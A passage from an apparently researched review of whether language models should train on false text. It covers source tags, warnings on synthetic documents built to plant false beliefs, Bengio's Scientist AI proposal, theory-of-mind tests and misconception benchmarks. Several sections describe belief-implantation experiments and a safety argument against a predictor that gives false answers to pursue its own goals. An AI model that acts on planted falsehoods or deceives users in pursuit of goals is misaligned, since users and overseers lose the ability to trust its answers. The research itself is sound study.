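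The two experiments may have had different results because Krasheninnikov's tags were very informative. A tag stood at the start of every definition, and learning which tag marked reliable definitions helped the model predict other training text. A famous university's name in the middle of an article is a much weaker clue. Slocum's documents also all supported the false claim, so the model had no conflict between good and bad sources to learn from. Web text probably falls between these extremes.

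Models favor some sources over others when the sources appear in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible information could reverse the preference. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models a hint about a multiple-choice question and told them how often the hint's source was right. The models moved towards the hinted answer even when the stated figure was 0%, which should have made them rule that answer out.

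A model can misjudge a source, or judge it correctly but not act on that judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates these two failures. Similarly, a label used in training may have no effect even if the model understands it.

### Documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues found that when they put warnings on their documents. They began one version with a sentence saying that the document was synthetic and designed to make language models believe something false. In another, they added a summary of the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. They labeled a third "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

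The warnings reduced the model's belief only in the least plausible claims and had little or no effect on the rest, even when they identified the specific errors. Yet when the researchers showed the model a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily detected the warning and answered no. Moving the warning into a conversation, at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply, made little difference.

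One method that did work was training the model on conversations that opened with an instruction saying that certain facts were false but the assistant must pretend they were true. When the researchers later removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. The same instruction helped less when placed above ordinary documents. It completely prevented belief in the least plausible claims but only weakened some signs of belief in the others.

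Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend gave the model a separate character to attach the falsehoods to, so its usual character stayed the same. This fits Joshi and colleagues' persona hypothesis that a model learns what different kinds of speaker would say. It may also explain why the warnings failed. A model can learn to predict a warned document by making the false claim more probable everywhere, since no other training text penalises it for repeating the claim without the warning. The questions and answers in Krasheninnikov's experiment did provide such a penalty. If this is right, labels will work best when the corpus also contains plain, unlabelled statements of the truth. Nobody has yet tested that combination at scale.

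### Source tags in pretraining

Most web documents already come with one label, the address of the site. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name above each document for the first 90% of pretraining and left it off for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. They gave the model the names as input but did not train it to predict them.

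A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens with these tags, matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. On TruthfulQA it scored 38.5%, against 35.2% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. That difference is only about 27 of the 817 questions in a single training run, which is weak evidence of a gain in truthfulness. The ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens scored 37.8%, so the tags may just have helped the model learn faster.

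The better evidence comes from putting a site's name in the prompt. The tagged model answered 54.7% of a set of common-sense questions correctly without a site name, 60.9% with the name of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with the name of 4chan. Wikipedia's name also made the model's writing less toxic, and even an invented address such as factquizmaster.com could improve its answers. The model had evidently learned that different kinds of site produce different kinds of answer, and could switch between them when prompted, much as the defenders of inclusion hope.

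But a site is a crude guide to truth. Gao and colleagues concluded from experiments with scrambled addresses that the tag's main role is to group documents from the same source. A model can learn from the tag that two posts came from the same forum, but it still has to learn whether the forum is reliable. Accuracy also varies within a site, since a good news site can publish a wrong article and a 4chan post can be right. The tags that Maini and colleagues attached to harmful passages are more specific, but they mark harm rather than falsehood.

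A model can also become dependent on tags. Gao and colleagues trained one model with tags throughout, and when tested without them it scored 28.8% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 42.7% for a model trained without tags. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a related problem with artificial languages. Models trained with tags were worse than ordinary models at inferring the hidden source of a short prompt, and caught up only when the prompt was long. Users' messages are often short and never carry a reliability tag, so a model always trained with source tags might be slower to detect that a two-line question repeats propaganda.

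Every model tested fell well short of a perfect score on *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy. The paper recommends this kind of pretraining as a promising direction. The models trained this way so far have been small and have lacked modern post-training, so we don't yet know how a current assistant would turn out.

### Scientist AI

The most ambitious plan for labelling comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, an organisation he launched in Montreal in June 2025. The central part of their proposed system, Scientist AI, is the Predictor, which would take a statement and return the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might return 0.05. Scientist AI would not continue text or hold conversations.

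*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a program to rewrite the whole corpus before training, a step called epistemic contextualization. Direct measurements, the results of running a program and proven statements would become factual statements. Everything else would become a communication act, a record that a particular source expressed something at a particular time and place. For example, a page from the Flat Earth Society would become a statement that the society had published those words.

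If the sorting is right, every record in the new corpus is true, because the society really did publish its page. The plan meets the aim of truth-only training while keeping all the false text. Bengio and colleagues argue that the rewritten corpus retains enough information, in principle, to predict the next word as an ordinary language model does.

The Predictor's target comes from Bayesian statistics. It starts with a prior *P*₀, a spread of probability over possible causal accounts of the world that favours simpler ones. Conditioning the prior on the dataset *D*ₙ of *n* records gives the posterior

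*P*ₙ(·) = *P*₀(· | *D*ₙ).

Training is meant to bring the Predictor's answers as close as computing power allows to the probability that each statement deserves given everything in the records. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the paper that first set out the proposal, stresses that several explanations usually fit the same data, and that a system which settles on one too early will be overconfident.

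### One piece of propaganda

In 1983 the *Patriot*, a newspaper in New Delhi, printed an anonymous letter claiming that American scientists had created the AIDS virus. The letter was Soviet disinformation, and newspapers in many other countries later repeated the story. An ordinary language model trained on the letter becomes more likely to produce the letter's sentences. Bengio's scheme would record that the *Patriot* printed a letter in 1983 whose unnamed author claimed that American scientists had created the virus.

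The Predictor then has to account for that record. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help. For any record of someone claiming *x*, these must include "*x* is true", so the Explainer must propose that American scientists did create the virus. It might also propose that Soviet intelligence was running a campaign to blame the United States. The Predictor assigns a probability to each statement and learns from how well they explain the records together.

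Bayes's rule gives the effect of each new record on the claim:

odds after = odds before × *P*(record | claim true) / *P*(record | claim false).

Suppose the odds that the claim is true start at 1 to 1,000, and a newspaper report is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Treating ten reports as independent would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and make the claim about as likely as not. The models in Schuster's experiment were prone to this mistake of counting repetitions. But if there was a Soviet campaign, we would expect ten reports whether or not the claim is true. Each report after the first few is then about as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so the odds barely change.

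Scientists later found the virus in a blood sample taken in Kinshasa in 1959, before anyone could have engineered it. That finding would enter the corpus as a factual statement, and it is almost impossible to reconcile with the letter's claim.

A user could then ask separately whether a claim is true and whether a source made it. The statement "American scientists created the AIDS virus" should get a probability near 0, while "In 1983 the *Patriot* printed a letter saying that American scientists created the AIDS virus" should get one near 1. An ordinary assistant has to work out from the wording which question the user means.

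### What the argument assumes

The system will separate the two questions only if facts usually explain what people say. Bengio and colleagues expect that they do, because people's beliefs mostly come from the world and one fact about a chemical can explain thousands of texts by different authors. Propaganda is a hard case because the writer's aims explain the text better than the facts do. The Predictor would need to infer those aims from the records, which may be difficult when the only texts about an obscure rumour are by the people spreading it.

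Bengio and colleagues also assume that the factual form of a sentence will keep its meaning in subjects where nearly every record is a communication act. The corpus would contain many measurements of temperature, for example, but hardly any measurements of a politician's motives. They say these assumptions need testing. They also require that nobody has selected the data to steer the finished system, as someone poisoning a corpus would try to do. The Predictor must train only on contextualized data, so it would not start from an existing language model.

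The safety argument is about a different danger, that the Predictor might develop goals and give false answers to pursue them. Training would never reward it for the effects of its answers, only for how well they fit a fixed set of records. Bengio and colleagues then prove, given certain conditions, that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those with a similar training loss, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one in a million were dangerous and training could raise the share at most a hundredfold, the risk would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues, without offering measurements, that both quantities should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers and nothing in training encourages them.

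The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. A Predictor that mistook a well-made hoax for fact could meet every condition of the safety argument and still misinform its users.

### What exists so far, and the objections

No trained Predictor has been published. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. In late November 2026, LawZero's list of research included two general papers on the proposal and an experiment on whether existing language models detect disturbances to their own activations. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article from the same month, describes the system as still being built. Funding is now less of an obstacle, since LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million.

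One objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as a fact. Under the rule, only measurements, computations and proofs qualify, but LawZero also gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, and that is a conclusion drawn from many studies. Bengio and colleagues say elsewhere that published scientific theories should count as communication acts, so that the system need not accept the current consensus, but they also allow the designers to give some scientific statements factual status. Even measurements usually reach a corpus through someone's report, and people sometimes invent data.

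The posterior assigns a probability of 1 to every record in the dataset. If a fabricated trial result were filed as a measurement, no amount of later evidence could lower its probability, whereas the same result filed as a communication act would remain open to doubt. Bengio and colleagues suggest data-quality checks to catch such errors, and they recommend classifying almost everything as a communication act. The risk of error is a good reason to do so, but the more strictly developers follow that recommendation, the fewer facts the Predictor has to base its judgements on.

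Contextualization would also be expensive and difficult in practice. It would have to cover a whole pretraining corpus, far more text than Maini and colleagues rewrote, and it may be unclear what a writer is claiming in a sarcastic post or a leading question. The program sorting the text would probably be a language model trained on unlabelled web text, and it could introduce its own misconceptions into the labels. Training the Explainer and evaluating its proposals would add to the expense.

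The most serious doubt is whether training would preserve the distinction. In Slocum's experiments, a model could understand a warning and still come to believe the document that followed it. A record that begins "the *Patriot* claimed" might fail in the same way, especially as Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to use one shared representation for a claim and for reports of that claim. They answer that their training, unlike Slocum's, would give the truth of the claim its own variable and penalise probabilities that don't fit the rest of the evidence. Krasheninnikov's results give this answer some support, since contradicting evidence led that model to discount a source, though only partly.

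Bengio and colleagues propose tests that could settle the question well before anyone builds the full system. Researchers would ask about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said, then check whether the two answers remain distinct when the claim is paraphrased, translated or contradicted. They could also fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized text and compare it with one trained on the original text. This comparison would cost far less than C$300 million and would show whether a model learns anything different from "someone wrote X" than from X.

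## Psychological tests of whether models track other people's false beliefs

Bengio's proposed tests check whether a model distinguishes a fact from what somebody said about it. Psychologists have tested a similar distinction in children since the 1980s, and researchers now give language models the same tests. These tests measure part of theory of mind, the ability to track what others believe, want and know. One argument for including false text in training is that a model needs this ability to help people who are mistaken, and might not develop it if trained only on true text. The tests show that large models have at least some of the ability, but provide much less evidence about which training text it came from.

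### One story told two ways

In a false-belief task, a character misses a change in the facts, and the model must work out what the character now thinks. Suppose John puts a book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, Mary moves the book to a basket. John comes back, and the story ends, "John thinks the book is in the". The correct next word is "box", although the book is in the basket. In the true-belief control, John stays and watches Mary move the book, so the correct word is "basket".

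A model that always names the first hiding place could succeed without the control, but would score 50% with it. To do well on both versions, a model has to use the information about what John saw.

In the classic false-belief test, a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it while he is at the playground. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) recounts the original results. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the cupboard where Maxi had left the chocolate, but 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds did.

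Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 and 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief tasks, about as many as a six-year-old. Tomer Ullman responded with slightly altered tasks, which the models failed. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Models correctly answered that Sam would expect chocolate, but many gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out that people also do worse on altered stories, though not as badly as the models did. Some of the models' errors may have come from a failure to understand that people can see through a transparent bag, rather than a failure to track beliefs. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe a study in which many of the errors disappeared once the story explained what a transparent bag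 lets people see.

### Forty-one open models

Kosinski and Ullman mostly tested closed models, whose training data might have included the stories. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models from five families on 192 passages written for an earlier study, with 12 stories in 16 versions each. The versions differ in whether the character sees the object being moved, which place the story mentions first, and which it mentions last. The final sentence also differs, mentioning either a belief ("John thinks the book is in the") or only an action ("John looks for the book in the").

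The researchers did not ask the models for an answer. They compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

score = log *p*(box) − log *p*(basket).

A positive score means the model favours the original place. A model counts as sensitive to what John knows if its score is reliably lower when he watches the move. This is a weaker requirement than answering correctly, because a model could favour "box" every time, but less strongly when John watches the move.

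Only 14 of the 41 models passed this weaker test. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for the 613 people who each completed one passage. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but the best performer, OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, was less than half the size of the largest model tested.

Trott and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities did not fully account for the human answers. Knowing whether the character had seen the move helped to predict what people would say, even after taking the models' probabilities into account. People may therefore learn something about belief that these models did not learn from text, although a better model might fully account for the human answers.

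### What the word "thinks" does

The final sentence had a surprisingly large effect. Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same passages to 17 models. They looked closely at the OLMo 2 family because its training data is public, so they could confirm that the passages were not in it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the end of pretraining.

| Parameters | False belief, action verb | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, action verb | True belief, "thinks" |
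|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

With an action verb, the 7-billion-parameter model almost always named the object's real location, whatever the character had seen. With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model usually named the old location, even when the character had watched the move. On a test that used only false-belief stories and the word "thinks", this larger model would have scored 94% and looked nearly perfect.

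Models seem to have learned this bias from the way people write. Writers tend to choose "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or wrong. A writer who knows that Bo went to the store, and that Alex is aware of it, would naturally write "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people, at a size well within the range they found in the models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also extracted a "think" direction from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding it to the activations for stories with an action verb made the model more likely to attribute a false belief, whether or not the character had one.

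So a model can learn a useful cue to mistaken belief from ordinary usage, without reading the mistaken person's own words, but it can also rely on that cue too much.

### When the ability appears in training

OLMo 2's developers also released copies of the models saved throughout training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the models scored above 80% on a standard grammar test after seeing 0.05% of their training tokens, but did not beat chance on false-belief stories until they had seen 12.5%. Their scores on the stories then fluctuated, while their grammar scores stayed stable.

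In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) found that most of the improvement came even later, towards the end of the first stage of pretraining. They compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family trained on roughly a tenth as much text. Pythia models of every size performed at chance, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite training on much more text. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved, which suggests that the ability requires both a large model and a lot of text. A filter that removed most of the available text might therefore weaken the ability simply by leaving too little to train on, though Pythia and OLMo 2 also differ in ways other than the amount of training text.

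Part of the late gain may come from a general shift towards naming the original location, rather than from better tracking of beliefs. In the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on false-belief stories with an action verb jumped at about the same time as accuracy on true-belief stories with "thinks" dropped. Such a shift would produce both changes.

Post-training helped most on false-belief stories with an action verb, where the model most needed to infer the belief. The 13-billion-parameter model improved markedly on these, while its scores on stories with "thinks" barely changed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found, across their wider set of models, that ordinary instruction training reduced this weakness but training for step-by-step reasoning made it worse. Post-training therefore seems to build on an ability that models already partly gain in pretraining, though not always reliably.

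Rivière and colleagues checked whether the models understood the rest of the story, because a model that has lost track of the book cannot reliably predict where John will look. Models generally learned to report where the object was and who had moved it before they did well on beliefs. But the 13-billion-parameter model made errors about the beliefs of the person who had moved the object. Mary always knows where the book is because she put it there, yet when John had a false belief, the model tended to attribute the same belief to Mary. Its answers reflected that someone in the story was mistaken, but not who. The same error with disinformation would lead a model to assume that the author of a hoax believes it.

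### Larger and newer models

Most of these models are small by current standards. The best evidence on newer ones comes from *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (October 2026), which tested three closed models and three sizes of the open model Qwen on characters' beliefs in stories. The Claude model gave fully correct answers in 895 of 900 cases, the Gemini model in 875 and the GPT model in 836. Qwen got 864 of 900 right with 27 billion parameters, but only 88 of 830 with 9 billion and 26 of 895 with 4 billion. Small models' low scores on this kind of test are therefore a poor guide to what frontier models can do.

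Using a belief is harder than inferring it. The same study included 43 simulated household tasks. When given the relevant belief, the Claude and GPT models each completed 40 and the Gemini model completed 39, but the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed only 23.

Newer models also seem to handle altered stories better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) used new alterations based on Ullman's principles, because newer models might have trained on the published ones. Models trained to reason before answering handled the alterations better than models without that training. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to more reliable problem-solving rather than a new kind of social understanding.

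Models from a year or two ago, at least, still do poorly on harder tests. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) used a program to search for stories that models get wrong, by varying who enters, leaves, speaks and moves things. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on the hardest stories, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's fell to zero.

### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

A correct answer on a false-belief test doesn't show how a model reached it. Models might need a lot of text about mistaken people to develop a mechanism just for beliefs. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked for such a mechanism and found a more general one.

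The problems come in three matching versions, each about a record that can go out of date. In the belief version, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off. Its owner then moves it to Juniper Lane, and the question is where Alice would go to find it. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. The third version is a few lines of Python. After *b = a.copy()*, the list *b* keeps its old values when *a* changes, just as Alice's belief stays the same when the truck moves. After *b = a*, both names refer to the same list, so *b* changes too.

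The researchers ran a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of these problems. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from one problem to the other and measured how much the answer shifted. One group of heads, in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether the record still matched the world. A later group retrieved the answer. The first group was largely the same for all three kinds of record. Across all the model's heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with those for code and 0.76 with those for photographs.

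They then steered the first group of heads. A direction taken from the photograph problems changed the model's answers about Alice slightly more than one taken from the belief problems did (111% of the effect), while a direction taken from code changed them less (75%). Directions from the belief problems transferred less well to the other tasks, with 68% of the full effect on photographs and 36% on code, so the mechanism is shared but not identical.

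Other work suggests the same. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) disabled the parts of 13 models that had been identified using belief tasks. For most of the task sets, this impaired entity tracking (following the state of people and things through a text) more than reasoning by analogy. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that models hold a colour in a general-purpose part of their activations that does not mark it as believed or real. A separate part, active when the question is asked, selects whether to read out the colour Anna believes or the true one.

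These results weaken the case that models need false text to understand false belief. A model could get practice from outdated software records, old maps and accurate history. A filter that correctly classified whole sentences as true or false would keep "Columbus thought he had reached Asia," because the sentence is true even though Columbus was wrong.

These findings don't settle the matter, though. Sahin and colleagues studied two models already trained on ordinary web text and did not vary the training data. The models might have developed the mechanism from stories about mistaken people, then reused it for photographs and code. The researchers also say that the models could be using shortcuts on their simple stories, and that they may have missed circuits specific to belief. They did not show that the signal they found is the truth direction that Ravfogel and colleagues studied, which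 formed in the toy model only when some of the training sequences were false.

### Fiction and dialogue

Fiction is an obvious candidate for text from which models could learn theory of mind, since many plots depend on a false belief. Romeo, for example, kills himself because he mistakenly thinks Juliet is dead. A direct test would pretrain matched models with and without fiction, dialogue or narrative and compare them on false-belief tasks, but no published study appears to have done this.

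The nearest pretraining experiment is Roland and So's *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026), which trained two copies of BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. Each copy read 2 billion words. One read only Wikipedia, while a quarter of the other's text came from novels. On new Wikipedia articles, the Wikipedia-only model guessed 65% of hidden words correctly and the other 63%, but the model trained on novels was better at predicting "she", "him", "know", "want", "could" and "would". Most of the sentences it generated were dialogue or described what a character did or felt. Novels evidently teach a model more about how people talk about minds, but Roland and So did not test whether it could work out what a character believes.

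Experiments with conversation have the same gap. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained small models on 29 million words of speech to children and compared them with models trained on other text, including film subtitles and Wikipedia. They tested the models on grammar and word meaning and found that speech to children had no special value. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reviews similar studies and concludes that training only on such speech helps mainly on very specific tests.

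In theory, the kind of text a model is trained on could matter. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) argued that news, books and encyclopaedias are poor sources for learning social understanding because they leave out whatever writer and reader both already know. The scores of recent frontier models suggest that this is less of an obstacle than it seemed, although those models have also had extensive post-training.

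*Explore Theory of Mind* comes closest to an ablation, but of fine-tuning data. It trained five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama on generated stories, and the share of stories that required theory of mind ranged from none to all. A high share was crucial for doing well on ToMi, an established set of false-belief questions, so specialised text does help. But these stories are about characters who miss events in invented rooms, and they contain no misinformation about the real world, so a developer could add thousands of them to a corpus that was otherwise strictly true.

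Researchers have proposed more direct experiments. Hu and colleagues suggest training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe". Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose leaving stories in the standard false-belief format out of the training data, to see whether models have learned a pattern from them. A more useful test of truth-only training would remove false assertions, keep accurate accounts of people's mistakes, and compare the resulting model with one trained on everything.

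### When the user is the one who is mistaken

In all these stories the mistaken person is a character. Models have done much worse when the mistaken person is the user, which is the situation an assistant faces more often. This evidence comes from KaBLE, the benchmark Suzgun and colleagues used for the results on first- and third-person beliefs described at the start. It has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In some tasks, the model must judge whether a statement is true. In others, it is told that the user or a third person believes something, then asked whether that person believes it. The remaining tasks are about knowledge, including what one person knows about another's knowledge, and test whether a model understands that people can believe something false but cannot know it.

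The 2025 journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, extended the study to 24 models. GPT-4o acknowledged users' true beliefs 98.2% of the time but their false ones only 64.4%. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to Nature Asia's press release (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, only slightly better than the 38.6% for older models. When the believer was a third person, such as Mary, the gap shrank from 15.5% in older models to 1.6% in newer ones.

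James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user says they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks the model what fraction the user believes people use. The model explains that the 10% figure is a myth instead of answering "10%".

The model can report the same belief when Mary holds it, so the likely cause is the fact-checking habit that Nguyen and Salim found, which post-training probably creates or strengthens. If so, adding misinformation to the pretraining data or removing it would not help. Developers could instead train assistants to acknowledge what a user thinks before disputing it.

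GPT-4o and R1 are now old, and nobody appears to have published KaBLE results for the frontier models of 2026. The newer models' high scores on stories are a poor substitute, because GPT-4o reported true beliefs almost perfectly but still failed on a third of users' false ones.

### Inferring a belief and knowing what people believe

False-belief stories give a model all the information it needs to answer. A model told where John left the book and that he was out of the room can infer his belief, even if it has never encountered that belief before. KaBLE's questions state the belief outright, and most of their false statements are small edits of facts rather than misconceptions that many people share.

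Real users often don't state the false belief behind their question. Someone who asks, "Will my arm show up on Bluetooth after the jab?" may have heard that vaccines contain microchips, but the question doesn't mention one. A model that knows the rumour can guess what the person has heard and address the worry. Without knowing it, a model might infer that the person expects some kind of transmitter, but it could easily take the question for a joke or explain how Bluetooth works. A model can pass tests about objects moved between boxes and baskets without knowing which false beliefs are common, who tends to hold them, or which other beliefs usually go with them.

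Only this second ability plainly needs the content of misinformation, and none of the tests in this section measures it. Tests on students' misconceptions come closer. Even for this ability, a model may not need the original posts. An opinion poll on how many people believe the microchip story and a news report about someone who refused a vaccine because of it are both accurate documents. Truth-only training could keep them if its filter could distinguish reports of a false belief from assertions of it. But polls and news reports may not yet cover a new or obscure rumour, and the posts may be the only record of what people believe.

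## Benchmarks of explaining errors, correcting false premises and detecting deception

School mathematics is good for testing whether a model knows which mistakes people make, because researchers have catalogued pupils' misconceptions for decades and can check answers exactly. Knowledge of common falsehoods should also help a model correct a question that assumes a myth, or notice that someone is trying to deceive it. But a model can also succeed at these tasks by knowing the truth well enough to see a conflict, which would count in favour of truth-only training, or by reacting to how the text is written.

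### One subtraction mistake

A child works out 52 − 17 and gets 45 instead of 35 because she subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, taking 2 from 7 and 1 from 5. Her rule gives the right answer to 68 − 25, where both top digits are larger, so a page of sums like that would not reveal the problem. Another child also gets 45, but he does so by borrowing ten and correctly taking 7 from 12, then forgetting to reduce the 5 in the tens column.

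The girl needs to learn why the order of the digits matters, while the boy may only need a reminder about the ten he borrowed. Their tutor can tell the two mistakes apart by setting 53 − 17, because she would answer 44 and he would answer 46. To choose that question, the tutor has to work through both wrong methods and see where their answers differ.

A model might do this without training on any child's wrong sums. The sentence "some children subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column" is true, so a truth-only training set could include it. A model that is good at arithmetic could then apply the rule it describes.

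### Training models on pupils' mistakes

In *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions*, Sonkar, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to imitate pupils who make one particular mistake in algebra. Their software generated step-by-step solutions to linear equations, some correct and some containing one of 20 mistakes that earlier studies had recorded in secondary schools. One such mistake is adding the number outside a bracket instead of multiplying by it, so that 3(*x* + 2) becomes 3 + (*x* + 2).

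The researchers first trained the model on correct solutions until it got at least 90% of problems right, then on solutions that all contained the same mistake. After 800 examples of the bracket mistake, the model reproduced it 89.7% of the time on problems where it could occur, but solved only 23.2% of all problems correctly. Accuracy also fell on problems where the mistake cannot occur, from 64.1% after 100 examples to 19.8% after 3,200.

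The model's overall accuracy could fall even when it did not learn the mistake. Another mistake turns *A*(*B* × *C*) into *A* × *B* × *A* × *C*. After 3,200 examples, the model reproduced this mistake only 9.4% of the time, but its overall accuracy had fallen to 18.8%.

Adding one correct solution for every four with the bracket mistake repaired most of the harm, raising overall accuracy from 23.2% to 87.4%. With equal numbers of correct and mistaken solutions, accuracy reached 90.8%, and the model could still reproduce the mistake more than 90% of the time. As in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with capital cities, false text did much less harm when the training data also included the truth.

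Training on several mistakes together may also protect a model's accuracy. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on ten mistakes at once, with between 100 and 800 examples of each. With more examples, the models got better at reproducing the mistakes, and their accuracy when asked to solve problems correctly rose from 93% to 98%. The models needed no extra correct solutions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the variety helped the models distinguish right steps from wrong ones. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, false text improved the models' grasp of the truth.

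The models needed to see the wrong steps to learn the mistakes. When the examples gave only final answers, no model reproduced the mistakes even 30% of the time. You can't tell from an answer alone where a method went wrong, as with the two children who both wrote 45. The models also needed many examples. With 80 examples of each mistake, they reliably learned only one of the ten. So a tutor would probably learn very little from wrong answers scattered across the web.

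### Diagnosing a pupil's mistake

Neither study tested the ability to recognise a mistake in a pupil's work or explain it, which is different from imitating it. There is some evidence that these abilities are linked. Liu and colleagues cite research in which pupils learned more when their science teachers knew pupils' misconceptions, beyond the effect of the teachers' subject knowledge. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called MISTAKE, which generates reasoning with realistic errors. The method made models better both at simulating students and at inferring their misconceptions.

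Noticing a mistake and identifying its cause seem to be separate skills. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) asked models to choose the misconception behind each of 220 errors from a list of 55. The best model, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, was right 54.5% of the time. Mistral 7B was the best at noticing pupils' mistakes, but it never got more than 25.5% of the diagnoses right. A model only needs to know the right answer to notice a mistake, but it also needs some idea of how pupils go wrong to diagnose one. Knowledge of falsehoods should therefore help most with diagnosis.

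Models also too often diagnose a pupil as having misunderstood a concept, even when there is too little evidence to say. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found this by comparing models' diagnoses with human ones on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. In one transcript, the pupil stated two division facts correctly before the recording became unclear. The human reference gave no diagnosis, but the models agreed on a conceptual gap. Agreement between models is therefore a poor check on a diagnosis.

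Models may hold more information about misconceptions than their diagnoses suggest. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, trained linear probes on the activations of six small models to distinguish 23 categories of misconception. The probes were right 41 to 47% of the time, compared with 9.6% for always naming the most common category. They did nearly as well when the model had been given the question but none of the possible answers. The models may have been predicting likely errors, or the probes may have partly detected the question's topic, since a question about subtraction makes subtraction mistakes likely.

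All of these models had already been trained on ordinary web text, so the results do not show whether they learned about misconceptions from pupils' mistakes or from teachers' accurate descriptions of them.

### Questions that assume a myth

Someone with advanced cancer might say that treatment cannot help at that stage and ask how to prepare their family. An answer that discusses only the family does not correct this false belief, and the person may forgo treatment that would have helped.

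In *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three cancer physicians judged models' answers to real patients' questions and found that they were generally accurate but often did not address false assumptions. The researchers then used language models to write questions that each assumed a myth, selected ones that models handled badly, and had physicians check them. On the resulting 585 questions, none of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet corrected the myth more than 43% of the time. Because the questions were selected to be hard, these models look worse than they would on ordinary ones.

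Newer models do better on at least some tests of this kind. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are not comparable with Cancer-Myth's because Anthropic used different questions.

The failures on Cancer-Myth do not seem to come mainly from a lack of medical knowledge. A system in which simulated doctors confer does well on medical exams, but it did worse on these questions than GPT-4o alone. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the role-play encouraged the models to build on the patient's assumptions instead of questioning them. Warning models about false assumptions raised success to 80%, but the warned models also objected to 41% of a separate set of 150 questions that physicians had judged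 sound.

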